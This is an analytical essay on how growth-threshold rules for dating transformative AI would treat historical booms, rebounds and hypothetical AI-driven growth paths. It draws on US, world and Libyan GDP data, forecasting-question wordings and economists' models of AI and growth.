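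Earlier slumps were deeper. World output fell by 14.5% in 1930–32 and by 13.8% in 1945–46, according to World Bank figures in Inquirer's *Pandemic drives broadest economic collapse in 150 years*. These figures are probably for output per person, which the Bank uses to rank recessions, so the falls in total output would be slightly smaller. They are also less certain than modern figures because historical estimates cover fewer countries. The Bank counts 14 global recessions between 1870 and 2020, and total output fell in nine of them, or about six times per century.

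If the world had regained all the lost output in one year, growth would have been 17% after the first of these slumps and 16% after the second, enough to pass a 15% test that has no peak clause. Such quick recoveries are unlikely, though. The United States took until 1936 to regain its 1929 output and until 1951 to pass its wartime peak. The fall in 1946 was also unusual because it reflected the return to a peacetime economy, with no plans to resume wartime weapons production.

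A growth rate without a baseline is a poor test for a recession as well as for a boom. Some economists have dated recessions with a simple threshold, such as world growth below 2.5%. Kose and Sugawara object that this would put 54 of the years since 1870 in recession, whereas the 14 recessions they identify cover only 21 years.

### The United States in depression and war

US output fell 26.3%, from $1,191 billion in 1929 to $877 billion in 1933, at 2017 prices, according to FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product*. The recovery took three years, but regaining all the lost output in one year would have required 36% growth, enough to pass a 30% test.

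The table shows growth in selected years and compares each year's output with the highest output in any earlier year. It uses the April 2026 revision in FRED's *Real gross domestic product (chain-type quantity index)*.

| Year | Growth | Output compared with the highest earlier year |
|---|---|---|
| 1934 | 10.8% | 18.4% below |
| 1935 | 8.9% | 11.1% below |
| 1936 | 12.9% | 0.3% above |
| 1941 | 17.7% | 17.7% above |
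| 1942 | 18.9% | 18.9% above |
| 1943 | 17.0% | 17.0% above |
| 1946 | −11.6% | 12.5% below |
| 1950 | 8.7% | 2.6% below |
| 2021 | 6.2% | 3.9% above |

From 1934 to 1936 growth averaged 10.9% a year, more than three times the present world rate, but the economy in 1936 was only 0.3% larger than in 1929. A rule requiring average growth of 10% over three years would have counted this recovery as a transformation. A 15% rule would have excluded it, even though it followed the Great Depression, one of the deepest peacetime slumps in any rich country.

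The war years are a harder case. US output rose by at least 17% in each of three consecutive years, and each year started from a new peak. This growth would have met a 15% rule with or without a peak clause, and also a rule requiring 15% in each of three years. War production caused the growth, but a rule based only on output cannot be used to distinguish it from a boom caused by AI.

Most of the wartime increase in output lasted after the war ended. Output in 1947 was 13.5% below its 1944 peak but still 53% higher than in 1940. The increase was real, so it is a false positive only because AI did not cause it. Requiring growth to last longer would have done little to exclude it, but requiring that AI cause the growth would have excluded it.

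The 2026 bet between MacAskill's side and Moll's sets a 15% threshold for growth in US output per person. On annual figures, growth in 1941 would have passed that threshold unless the population grew by more than 2.3% that year. Another war on that scale before the end of 2033 is unlikely, but it could win the bet for MacAskill's side even if AI contributed nothing to growth.

A 30% threshold would have excluded the war boom, and so would a requirement that output double within four years. Output rose by 78% in the fastest four years, from 1939 to 1943, and took six years to double, from 1938 to 1944.

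Long averages were worse at excluding false positives. US growth averaged 10.3% a year from 1933 to 1943, which would have passed both of the ten-year thresholds for world growth, 6% and 10%, in the questions that the 2022 essay on Metaculus discusses. But the decade began at the bottom of the Depression, and growth from the 1929 peak to 1943 averaged only 4.9% a year. The ten-year average was still 6.3% in 1946, when output had fallen 12.5% from its wartime peak.

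### The Metaculus question on a US growth record

Metaculus' *Will the US set a new annual GDP growth rate record high*, which opened on 20 February 2019, asks about the years before 2030. According to a copy of the rules in Manifold's question of the same name, the question would originally have resolved yes if annualised quarterly growth exceeded 13.4%. An edit two days later changed this to annual growth above 8.7%, the figure for 1950.

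The 13.4% seems to have come from 1950 as well. In the quarterly version of FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product*, the annualised rates for the four quarters of that year are 16.7%, 12.7%, 16.4% and 7.9%. To combine them, multiply the four growth factors and take the fourth root:

(1.167 × 1.127 × 1.164 × 1.079)^(1/4) ≈ 1.134

Output in the last quarter of 1950 was therefore 13.4% higher than a year earlier. If this is where the number came from, the old wording compared a whole year's growth with a single quarter's growth scaled up to a yearly rate. On the current data, annualised growth exceeded 13.4% in four quarters before 2019 (two in 1950, one in 1952 and one in 1978), so 13.4% was not a record on the measure the question used.

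During the pandemic, US growth would have met the old wording 20 months after the edit, in a year when US output fell by 2.1%. On 29 October 2020, BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, Third Quarter 2020 (Advance Estimate)* (2020) put annualised third-quarter growth at 33.1%, about two and a half times the old threshold. Later estimates were also above the threshold, at 33.4% in BEA's December 2020 release and 34.9% in FRED data from December 2025.

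Without annualising, US output fell by 9.0% in the second quarter of 2020 and rose by 7.5% in the third, according to BEA's *Gross Domestic Product (Third Estimate), Corporate Profits (Revised), and GDP by Industry* (2020). If output in the first quarter was 100, it fell to 91 and then recovered only to 97.8. The annualised figures, a fall of 31.4% followed by a rise of 33.4%, could easily give the impression that output ended slightly higher than it began.

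Under the new wording, the rebound did not qualify because annual growth in 2021 was 6.2%, short of the required 8.7%. The quarterly fall of 9.0% became an annual fall of only 2.1% because the annual average combined the second quarter with three better ones. A recovery that merely restores lost output can meet the new wording only after an annual fall of at least 8.0%.

The edit fixed the worst problem, but the question still wrongly describes 8.7% as an all-time high. US growth reached 18.9% in 1942, according to DBnomics' *Table 1.17.1. Percent Change From Preceding Period in Real Gross Domestic Product*. The 8.7% is only a postwar record. It came just after a small recession, and even after that year's growth, output was still below its 1944 peak.

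On Metaculus, 153 forecasters have put the chance of a new record before 2030 at 12.2%. A copy of the question on Manifold has stood at 24%. Both figures include the chance of a record without AI, since a deep recession followed by a fast recovery would also count.

A rebound can set a growth record even in annual data. In February 2021, Metaculus forecasters began predicting whether US growth that year would be the highest of the 21st century (*Will US real GDP growth in 2021 set a new record*, 2021). The 72 forecasters put the probability at 88%, and the question resolved yes. But over 2020 and 2021 together, the economy grew by an average of about 2% a year, which is an ordinary rate.

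### Libya's rebound and its oil boom

Libya's economy shrank by 62.1% in 2011, during the civil war that overthrew Gaddafi, and grew by 123.1% in 2012, according to World Bank data in CEIC's *Libya Gross Domestic Product*. This rebound would pass the most demanding growth test in the debate about AI takeoff, a doubling of output in one year, if the test applied to a single country and did not require output to exceed its previous peak.

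Libya was still much poorer than before the war. Its output, at 2010 prices, fell from $74.8 billion in 2010 to $28.4 billion in 2011, according to CEIC's companion series. Growth of 123.1% then raised it to about $63.3 billion, 15% below the peak. Returning to the peak in one year would have taken growth of 164%, and meeting a clause that requires output above 130% of the previous peak would have taken 243%.

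Estimates of the rebound also differ. Trading Economics' *Libya GDP Annual Growth Rate* gives 104.4% for 2012, which would leave output about 23% below its peak. A gap of 19 percentage points is large for one year's growth, but wars make it hard to collect statistics. The gap doesn't matter here because, under each estimate, output more than doubled but didn't pass its earlier peak.

The simple mean of the two years' growth rates, −62.1% and +123.1%, is +30.5%, which would wrongly pass a 30% threshold for average growth. The correct average is the compound rate, which is −8.0% a year.

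Libya's economy grew by 26.7% in 2017, enough to pass a 15% or 20% threshold, even though output was still below its 2010 level. It was the second year of apparently explosive growth caused by the same war, five years after the first.

The 1960s were different. Libya had begun to export oil, and its economy grew from one new peak to the next. World Bank data in Statistics Times' *GDP Growth of Libya* (2024) give these growth rates:

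| Year | Growth | Output, if 1961 is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 32.5% | 133 |
| 1963 | 35.0% | 179 |
| 1964 | 45.1% | 260 |
| 1965 | 28.1% | 333 |
| 1966 | 18.6% | 395 |

Libya's boom meets nearly every rule. Growth exceeded 30% in three consecutive years, output rose to at least 130% of its earlier peak in each of those years, and output doubled within three years. Over five years, growth averaged 31.6%. A rule requiring 30% growth in each of five years would have excluded Libya, because growth fell to 28.1% in the fourth year and 18.6% in the fifth.

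Libya's growth lasted for several years. Output per person rose from about $3,000 in 1961 to $13,900 in 1968, according to FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for Libyan Arab Jamahiriya*. This growth came from selling oil abroad, though someone living in Libya might reasonably have called it a transformation. Guyana's recent oil boom is a similar case.

A country's GDP can pass its earlier peak without much new production inside its borders. Irish GDP, for example, jumped in 2015 largely because multinational companies moved valuable assets, including intellectual property, to their Irish subsidiaries. A peak clause would not have excluded this jump, because Ireland had not just been through a slump. A sensible test on a small country would need an output measure that excludes such transfers.

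### Which rules the cases would have met

The next table applies the 15% and 30% thresholds and the four-year doubling to these cases, as if each rule covered the economy in question.

| Case | Growth | Earlier peak passed? | Rules met |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, 1964 | 6.6% | Yes | None |
| World, 2021 | At most 6.6% | Yes, by at most 3.6% | None |
| US, 1934–36 | 10.8%, 8.9%, 12.9% | Only in 1936, by 0.3% | None |
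| US, 1941–43 | 17.7%, 18.9%, 17.0% | In every year | 15% for one year and for three, even with a peak clause |
| US, third quarter of 2020 | 34.9% annualised | No | 30% on annualised quarterly figures, without a peak clause |
| US, 2021 | 6.2% | Yes, by 3.9% | None |
| Libya, 1962–64 | 32.5%, 35.0%, 45.1% | In every year | 30% for one year and for three, and the doubling, even with a peak clause |
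| Libya, 2012 | 123.1% | No, 15% short | 30% for one year and the doubling, without a peak clause |
| Libya, 2017 | 26.7% | No | 15% for one year, without a peak clause |

A peak clause removes the American quarter and both Libyan rebounds, but not the war boom or the oil boom. A rule about world output works well for those two. Libya's economy was far too small to noticeably affect the world total, and American wartime growth of 18.9% would have added only 4.7 percentage points to world growth if the United States produced a quarter of the world's output.

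World output also doesn't rise when a company moves a patent from one country to another. War can still cause a boom in world output, but a world war reduces output in some countries while raising it in others.

### How far output would have to fall

If output falls and then returns exactly to its old peak, a growth rate of *g* requires a fall of *g*/(1 + *g*). The table also shows two ways a smaller fall can produce the same growth rate.

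| Growth figure | Fall, if output regains its old peak a year later | Fall, if output returns to a 3% trend a year later | Fall in one quarter, if the next quarter reverses it and the figure is annualised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 5.7% | None | 1.4% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 3.6% | 2.4% |
| 15% | 13.0% | 7.7% | 3.4% |
| 30% | 23.1% | 18.4% | 6.3% |

In the middle case, output starts at 100 and normally grows by 3% a year, so it would ordinarily reach 106.1 after two years. If output instead stays flat in the first year and returns to trend in the second, it grows by 6.1% in the second year. An economy can therefore cross a single-year threshold of 6% after a pause in growth, even without a recession.

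Annualised quarterly figures are by far the most likely to produce false positives. A 6.3% fall in output in one quarter, fully reversed in the next, is enough to produce an annualised growth rate of 30%, and US output fell 9.0% in the spring of 2020. With annual figures, the fall would have to be almost four times as large to produce the same growth rate.

These are minimum falls, because they assume a full recovery within a year. If output regains only a share *s* of the loss in the first year of recovery, growth after a fall of *d* is *sd*/(1 − *d*). Solving for the fall gives

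*d* = *g*/(*g* + *s*)

In 1934 the US economy regained about 30% of what it had lost since 1929. In 2012 Libya regained about 75% of its loss, if the higher estimate of its growth is right.

| Share of the loss regained in the first year | Fall needed for 15% growth | Fall needed for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13% | 23% |
| 75%, as in Libya in 2012 | 17% | 29% |
| 30%, as in the US in 1934 | 33% | 50% |

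Recovery from a world slump like that of 1930–32 would not pass a 15% growth test at either historical pace. After a fall of 14.5%, growth in the first year of recovery would be about 5% at the American pace and 13% at the Libyan pace. A somewhat deeper slump, or ordinary growth on top of the recovery, could raise the Libyan figure above 15%.

Slow recoveries mainly cause false positives under rules that combine a long period with a low threshold. West Germany and Japan took years to regain their prewar output after 1945. An economy that has lost half its output and then grows by 10% a year needs just over seven years to return to its peak. Even if growth then stopped, the ten-year average would be 7.2%, enough to pass a 6% test. World output after 1300 came close to counting as an abrupt acceleration because of the same weakness. A peak clause would remove this weakness in both cases.

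A recovery could falsely trigger a threshold of 30% annual growth in world output only after a disaster far outside modern experience. The world would have to lose at least 23% of its output, eight times the fall of 2020 and well over the loss in the Great Depression, and then regain nearly all of it within a year. The World Bank notes that deeper recessions tend to have stronger first-year recoveries, but its evidence comes from much milder slumps, so we can't infer from it how quickly the world would recover from losing a quarter of its output.

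The cause of the fall probably matters as much as its size. BEA attributed the American rebound of 2020 to efforts to reopen businesses and resume activities interrupted by the pandemic. The shops and factories were still there, so output could return within months. After a war that destroys them, people have to rebuild first, which spreads growth over many years. A recovery is therefore most likely to pass a test of 30% world growth after a shutdown that idles a quarter of the economy for most of a year but leaves its buildings, machines and workforce largely intact.

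## Whether a short boom caused by AI should count

Requiring output to exceed its earlier peak excludes recoveries, and requiring AI to be the cause excludes booms caused by wars and oil windfalls. Neither requirement excludes a boom in which AI raises output far above its earlier peak and growth then returns to normal. People who agree on every fact about such a boom could still disagree about whether it marked the arrival of transformative AI.

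### Level effects and growth effects

A new technology can make an economy richer in two ways. In a level effect, output rises to a higher level and then grows at its old rate. In a growth effect, the growth rate stays higher.

Suppose world output starts at 100 and would grow by 3% a year without AI. AI then raises output by half over three years, which takes growth of 14.5% a year. The table shows what happens if growth then returns to 3% or stays at 14.5%.

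| Years after the start | No AI | Growth returns to 3% | Growth stays at 14.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 109 | 150 | 150 |
| 5 | 116 | 159 | 197 |
| 10 | 134 | 184 | 386 |
| 20 | 181 | 248 | 1,493 |

If growth returns to 3%, output is 37% higher in year 3 and every later year than it would have been without AI, so the economy stays about 11 years ahead of its old path. This is a level effect, which shifts the line upward on a logarithmic chart of output, whereas a growth effect would make the line steeper.

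Whether a one-time rise in output passes a one-year growth test depends on how quickly it happens. If output grows by 30%, 12% and 3% in three successive years, it ends about 50% higher, and the boom passes a 30% test in its first year. If the same gain is spread evenly over the three years, growth is about 14.5% a year, which narrowly fails even a 15% test.

AI can also raise both the level of output and its long-run growth rate. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, describes a projection by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek in which AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive. Cognitive work is about 60% of the economy, so output rises by 0.3 × 0.6, or 18%, over ten years. The same workers also innovate faster, which permanently adds one percentage point to annual growth. That extra point takes about 17 years to add as much to output as the level effect, so a test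 covering only the first decade would mostly pick up the level effect.

### Which kinds of automation make growth last

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews economists' models of AI and growth. In these models, how long fast growth lasts depends mainly on whether machines can replace people or only help them.

If a bakery has one baker, a tenth oven adds almost nothing. When machines and people complement each other like this, better or more plentiful machines raise output for a while, until the shortage of people holds it back. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. Machines alone can keep output growing if the elasticity is above one, but if it is below one, the scarcer input limits output.

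Suppose machines worth 100 can produce output worth 40 a year without people, and their owners reinvest a quarter of it, or 10. The stock of machines then grows by 10% a year, and output eventually grows at the same rate. If we ignore wear and tear, the growth rate is *sA*, where *s* is the share of output reinvested and *A* is output per unit of capital. Growth stays at 10% if *A* is fixed, rises to 20% if *A* doubles, and keeps accelerating if *A* keeps rising.

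| Assumption about automation | Long-run result |
|---|---|
| Machines improve but still need people to work with them | A small gain at most, then the old growth rate |
| Robots can replace workers, but making robots still takes people | A one-time gain |
| Machines can replace people throughout production, but do not improve | Lasting faster growth |
| Machines can replace people throughout production and keep improving | Growth that keeps accelerating |
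| Machines can replace people in both production and research | Growth that accelerates even faster, towards infinite output in a finite time |
| Machines can replace people, but production needs a fixed resource that nothing can replace | Fast growth that ends when the resource runs short |

The second row comes from a model by Mookherjee and Ray in which robots help to make robots. In that model, growth lasts only if one unit of robot work can produce more than one unit of new robot work when capital is plentiful. Otherwise the supply of robots depends on the supply of people, and output reaches a new ceiling.

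In the 2025 revision of their review, Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not. They also doubt that natural resources will stop growth soon. Payments for natural resources make up less than 5% of world income, and people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth. If machines can do all the work and payments for resources make up 5% of income, the long-run growth rate is 20 times the rate of technological progress. If people are still needed and payments for machines make up a third of income, it is about 1.5 times that rate.

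The models show what would follow from each assumption, but Trammell and Korinek do not estimate how likely each one is. An economy could move from one row to another. As long as someone can build machines that do all work at some cost, rising wages will eventually make those machines profitable. A short boom could therefore end and a lasting one begin decades later.

### Anthropic's scenario with 15% growth

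Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, model the US economy month by month up to the start of 2030. The Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI company Anthropic, published the paper. The economists present its three scenarios as illustrations and assign them no probabilities.

Each scenario divides the economy into tasks and specifies how many of them AI can affect, how widely people use it, and how much it raises productivity where they do. In the extreme scenario, AI can affect half of all tasks by 2030, and people use it 60% of the time on those tasks, so it performs 30% of the economy's work. It more than doubles productivity where people use it, and 90% of that use replaces workers. No new tasks appear for people to do.

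To a first approximation, the rise in total factor productivity is labour's share of income multiplied by the share of work done with AI and by the gain on that work, measured as a logarithm:

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.144

The exact solution is a gain of 13.4%. Because firms also accumulate much more capital, output ends up 32% higher than without AI.

This formula gives the total gain so far, so AI adds to productivity growth only while people are extending it to more work or it is getting better at the work it already does. If both stopped in 2030, the gain would remain, but AI would add no further growth through this channel.

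US growth reaches 15.4% in the year before January 2030. Korinek and colleagues measure growth as a change in logarithms, so this equals an ordinary growth rate of 16.6%. That would meet a definition that requires peak growth of 15%, but not one that requires 30%. US output would be 40% higher than in mid-2026, well short of a doubling.

They do not test whether this growth lasts. They note that income per person would double every five years if the rate were sustained, but the simulation ends in 2030, largely because they leave out rapid progress in robotics. Their assumptions about adoption suggest growth might slow. The share of tasks AI can affect and the share of those tasks people use it for both follow S-shaped curves, and they limit AI to the 62% of work that is cognitive. Extending the curves beyond 2030 gives the following path.

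| Start of year | Share of all work done with AI | Increase over the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 17% | 10 points |
| 2030 | 30% | 13 points |
| 2031 | 42% | 12 points |
| 2032 | 51% | 9 points |
| 2033 | 57% | 5 points |
| 2035 | 61% | 1 point |

The simulation therefore ends when AI is taking over new work at almost its fastest rate. AI could keep improving at the work it already does, but cheaper cognitive work adds less and less to output when manual work remains scarce. Displaced workers who find new jobs could support growth for a few more years.

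Faster research does not make growth last in this model either. A permanent increase in research spending eventually raises the stock of ideas but leaves its long-run growth rate unchanged. By 2030 the stock is only 0.6% larger than without AI. Korinek and colleagues think this is probably an underestimate because they leave out some ways research could speed up automation. So the scenario is good evidence about what 15% growth might involve, but very weak evidence about how long it would last.

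### What economists usually forecast

Most of the 14 forecasts that Cunningham collected treat AI as a one-time shock that gradually raises productivity or output over about five or ten years. Goldman Sachs, for example, forecast that generative AI would eventually raise world output by 7% over a decade. Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise US productivity by at most 0.71% in ten years.

The Penn Wharton Budget Model is the clearest example of a level effect. In its projections, AI raises US output by 1.5% by 2035, nearly 3% by 2055 and 3.7% by 2075. AI's contribution to annual growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and then fades.

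Economists who forecast a gain over ten years may expect it to continue afterward. Economists at the IMF chose a five-year horizon because their method does not capture AI's long-term, transformational effects. Most of the economists who produced these forecasts didn't set out to test whether growth would last, so not all of the forecasts are evidence against lasting growth.

A few of the forecasts include lasting or accelerating growth. In the GATE model, built by the research organisation Epoch AI, world growth reaches 30% a year by 2035 under the standard settings, but its lead author, Ege Erdil, expects such growth to take longer. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, every group's median forecast for growth under rapid AI progress is higher for 2045–2049 than for 2025–2029, though the typical respondent seems to expect a modest effect on growth.

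### Why the first years can look alike

In the worked example, the two AI paths are identical for three years, so no test that uses only output could tell them apart before the fourth year. Telling them apart would take longer with real data because growth varies from year to year and statisticians revise their figures.

The opposite mistake is also possible, since a growth explosion could begin very slowly. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) discusses a paper by Charles Jones, one of the economists behind Anthropic's model, and Christopher Tonetti. They find that AI might raise output by only 4% by 2040, and that an explosion might become detectable only after 2100. A 4% gain over 14 years adds less than 0.3 percentage points a year. By the two-standard-deviation rule of thumb, it would take about 50 years of calm growth to distinguish that from noise.

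The economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of a lasting acceleration, including a rising growth rate and a rising share of income for the owners of capital. According to Trammell and Korinek, he concluded that the evidence up to 2020 did not, on balance, point to such an acceleration. But these signs could also appear in a boom that ends. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, capital's share rises from 40% to 55% of income by 2030, and that rise would have occurred even if growth collapsed the following year.

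Looking at what still requires people would probably be more informative. Fast growth could continue if factories could build and run more factories without them, but the boom would be more likely to fade if each new data centre still depended on scarce electricians.

### Benjamin Jones's doubts about lasting 30% growth

The economist Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's 2021 report on explosive growth, thinks growth of 30% a year is very unlikely and especially doubts that it could last. Ten years at that rate would multiply output by 13.8, as much as 89 years at 3%. A century would multiply it by about 250 billion.

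Jones's main argument is that growth comes to depend on bottlenecks, the things people still want and cannot easily produce, as in Davidson's example of the human carers. In 2018, for example, an Illinois farmer with one combine harvester brought in 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours. Such machines made food much cheaper, and agriculture shrank from about half of US output to a couple of percent.

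He also points to the cost of replacing equipment and infrastructure so quickly, and he expects resistance from workers and owners who stand to lose. Research has its own bottlenecks, because even a brilliant AI might have to wait years for a new particle collider to test its theories.

Davidson replied that world output could rise enormously before bottlenecks limited growth. If everyone consumed as much as people who now spend $1 million a year, average income would rise a hundredfold, and no one would have to invent a new way of living. Doing that in 18 years would take about 30% growth a year. Jones objected that Davidson was describing poor countries catching up, which would require AI to solve problems such as corruption and conflict. Davidson answered that differences in skill explain part of the gap between countries, and that AI could supply the missing skills directly.

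They also disagreed about the size of the gain if AI made half of all tasks infinitely productive. Jones calculated that income per person would rise by 50%, while Davidson calculated that output would quadruple. Davidson's result follows from a standard formula with two equally important groups of tasks, *a* and *b*:

*Y* = (½*a*^ρ + ½*b*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

He sets ρ to −½, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of two thirds. As *a* grows without limit, *a*^ρ falls to zero and *Y* approaches (½)^(−2) × *b*, or four times *b*. The table applies the formula to other elasticities and shows how long the whole gain could support 30% growth.

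| Elasticity between tasks | Total rise in output | Years of 30% growth it could support |
|---|---|---|
| 0.37, which gives Jones's figure | 1.5 times | 1.5 |
| 0.5, the value in Anthropic's model | 2 times | 2.6 |
| 0.67, Davidson's value | 4 times | 5.3 |

All three rows are level effects, since even infinite productivity in half the economy produces a finite gain. With Jones's figure, the boom could pass a one-year rule but not complete a doubling, while with Davidson's it could pass a five-year rule. The formula leaves out extra capital and the movement of workers into tasks that remain slow, both of which could prolong the boom. Nobody knows the elasticity for an economy full of advanced AI, so the formula can't determine how long a boom would last.

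By the end of the exchange, Jones found 30% growth more plausible if it lasted only a limited period, such as a decade. Davidson agreed that such growth becomes less plausible the longer it lasts. He added that it might last longer if GDP included consumption by AI systems and robots as well as by people. A rule on world output would then need to specify whose consumption counts.

### A boom in building data centres

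Companies can also raise GDP by building data centres for AI that has not yet proved useful. Such a boom is a borderline case because expectations about AI cause it, while AI itself may do very little of the economy's work.

Investment raises growth only while it is increasing. If GDP is 100 and spending on data centres rises from 1 to 3, it can add up to two percentage points to growth that year. If spending stays at 3 the next year, it adds nothing, and a return to 1 would subtract about two points. The effect on a single country's GDP is smaller if the chips are imported, or if companies cancel other construction because data centres are using the workers and electricity.

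Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, an American research organisation, says AI spending is strong while other parts of GDP are weak. He considers this spending fragile because it could fall sharply. He thinks rising share prices have so far supported the economy more than AI investment has, by making shareholders feel richer and spend more, and that this support is even more fragile.

An investment boom alone is unlikely to pass the usual tests. If the economy otherwise grew by 3%, data-centre spending would have to increase by 12% of GDP in a single year to bring growth to 15%. In 2023 Goldman Sachs thought AI investment might approach 1% of US GDP by 2030. In the GATE model, investment in computing may exceed 10% of world output, but building up to that level over five years would add only about two percentage points a year to growth.

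Investment could still make up much of a larger boom. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, the capital stock in 2030 is 56% larger than without AI. Since capital is normally worth about 3.5 years of output, the extra capital is worth nearly two years of the country's output without AI. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that five years of saving at historical rates would not provide as much capital as they assume. They assume more partly because the world market can finance computing equipment. Part of the boom's growth could therefore disappear once companies had built the machines they wanted, even if the machines worked perfectly.

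### What a short boom would change

The best reason to count a short boom is that the change itself would cause much of the upheaval. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, unemployment reaches 11.9% overall and 17.9% among cognitive workers by 2030. Total labour income is almost the same as it would have been without AI, although the economy is a third larger. A government would have to deal with these effects whether output grew by 15% or 2% afterwards.

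Unlike a recovery, a level effect leaves the economy richer than it has ever been. The AI that caused the boom still exists afterward, along with any dangers it poses.

The case against counting a short boom is that it would raise output far less than the Industrial Revolution has. At 3% annual growth, world output rises by 50% every 14 years. That is little more than half a doubling, whereas by Hanson's count output has already doubled more than nine times in the industrial era. A 50% rise in three years would be extraordinary, but if growth then returned to normal, people 50 years later might see it as a severe disruption rather than a new economic era.

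However, it would be unreasonable to require growth that never slows. Growth at 30% must end eventually, and even the hundredfold rise in Davidson's example would be a level effect if it stopped once everyone was rich. The size of the total gain therefore seems more important than whether economists would call it a level effect or a growth effect. A permanent fourfold rise in output is much more plausibly transformative than a 50% rise, even if both booms end.

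## How the rules date the same growth paths

People who agree about what will happen to the economy can still disagree about the year in which it should count as transformed. The table applies five rules to six invented paths for world output. Output is 100 in year 0, after many years of 3% growth. In the rebound, the single jump and the boom that collapses, growth is 3% again from year 4 on. Growth of exactly 30% meets a 30% threshold.

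| Path | Output in years 0–3 | 30% over the previous year | 130% of the earlier peak | 30% in three consecutive years | Ten-year average above 6% | Doubling within four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebound | 100, 70, 95, 103 | Year 2 | Never | Never | Year 11 | Never |
| Single jump | 100, 135, 139, 143 | Year 1 | Year 1 | Never | Never | Never |
| Steady 20% | 100, 120, 144, 173 | Never | Never | Never | Year 2 | Year 4 |
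| Steady 30% | 100, 130, 169, 220 | Year 1 | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
| Leap from 3% to 100% | 100, 200, 400, 800 | Year 1 | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 1 | Year 1 |
| Boom and collapse | 100, 130, 169, 110 | Year 1 | Year 1 | Never | Year 2 | Never |

### Why some of the dates are surprising

An economy that grows by a steady 20% a year never meets any of the three 30% rules, but it doubles within four years and is 6.2 times its starting size after ten. The economy with the single jump meets two of those rules in its first year but is only 1.8 times its starting size after ten years.

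At a steady 30%, the ten-year average passes 6% in year 2, when output is 169 and has not yet doubled. The ten-year rule is met this early, despite its long window, because it requires a total rise of only 79%. Output already rose 27% in the eight ordinary years before the boom, so the boom has to raise it by only a further 41%. If output had been flat in those eight years, the average would have passed 6% a year later.

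The rebound meets the ten-year rule in year 11, long after the recovery is over, although the economy grows by 3% that year, as it does in the years around it. The ten-year average is 6.4% in year 11 because it is measured from the trough, when output was 70, and output has since reached 130. The average is 2.4% the year before and 3.5% the year after.

The single jump narrowly fails the ten-year rule, with an average of 5.8%.

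The boom that collapses is identical to steady 30% growth until the end of year 2. By year 3 its output is 110, almost what 3% growth would have produced without any boom, but it has already met three of the rules. Requiring three years of 30% growth excludes it, but also excludes the single jump, in which output stays high. A rule could include the jump and still exclude the collapse by requiring output to stay above 130% of the old peak for three years.

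When growth leaps to 100% a year, the doubling rule gives the same date as a one-year rule, because output that doubles in one year has also doubled within four. Under Christiano's test, which AI Impacts quotes, this is a fast takeoff, because output rose by only 13% in the four years before the leap. A rule requiring three years of at least 30% growth would not be met until output was eight times its starting level.

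A wording mistake can make a rule useless. By July 2026, the title of Metaculus' *How many FLOP will be used in the largest ML training run* referred to the first year in which world output "exceeds 30% of its peak". Its author presumably meant that output would exceed the peak by 30%. Under the literal wording, every year in the table qualifies, even the trough, when output is 70.

### Dating the milestone to the start or the end

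A rule that covers several years doesn't specify which of them is the date of the milestone. The table shows the two possible dates for the steady 30% path, using the shortest run of years in which output doubles.

| Rule | First year of the qualifying period | Last year of the qualifying period |
|---|---|---|
| 30% over the previous year | Year 1 | Year 1 |
| 30% in three consecutive years | Year 1 | Year 3 |
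| Doubling within four years | Year 1 | Year 3 |
| Ten-year average above 6% | Year −7 | Year 2 |

Dating transformative AI to the start of the qualifying period works well for the three-year rule and the doubling, since both then give the year in which growth picked up. For the ten-year average, it gives an absurdly early date, eight years before the boom.

Cotra's definition, as nostramus quotes it, uses the year in which someone develops the software. Forecasters answering Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval* (2018) have to consider when a doubling is finished. Suppose the software appears at the end of 2035 and output grows 20% a year from 2036 on. Output in 2039 is then more than double its 2035 level. Two forecasters who expect this same future could give different dates, 2035 under Cotra's definition and 2039 under the Metaculus question.

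The choice of rule matters more when there is a deadline. *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (WilliamKiely, 2020) sets a deadline of 2050. If the doubling has to be complete by then, a boom with 20% growth must begin by 2046. An equally strong boom that began in 2048 would miss the deadline, even though it would already have produced two years of unprecedented growth.

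The end date suits a bet, because both sides can settle as soon as the period is over, while the start date suits a history of AI or a comparison with the year a particular system appeared. But nobody can identify the start date at the time, because in year 1 no one can tell whether 30% growth will last. Anyone worried about a point of no return has to decide what to do before year 3. A person could reasonably act on the first strong year, settle bets on the last, and later record the first as the date of the transformation, but should say which date a forecast refers to.

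### Waiting for the statistics

Annual figures add a delay under every rule. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* includes an estimate for the year just ended in its April edition. The World Bank usually adds a year's national accounts to its main database around the middle of the following year. RyanBeck's (2022) question, *What will world real GDP growth per capita be*, closes on 1 January 2123 and is scheduled to resolve seven months later, on 2 August. WilliamKiely's question leaves no such gap and is scheduled to resolve on 1 January 2050, when statisticians will not yet have published output for 2049.

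Seven months is a short wait when the economy grows by 3% a year. At 30%, output rises by another 17% in that time, and at 100% it rises by 50%.

Growth estimates can also be revised after they are first published. Manifold planned to settle a market on world growth in 2025 with the first IMF *Outlook* of 2026 that reported the final figure, but later editions can still change it. BEA has repeatedly revised its figure for the American rebound of 2020.

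A revision to either year can change the result. Suppose the first estimates put output at 100 and then at 130.5, which passes a 130% rule. If statisticians later raise the earlier figure by 1%, to 101, output would have to reach 131.3 to pass, so the economy no longer qualifies even though the estimate for the boom year is still 130.5.

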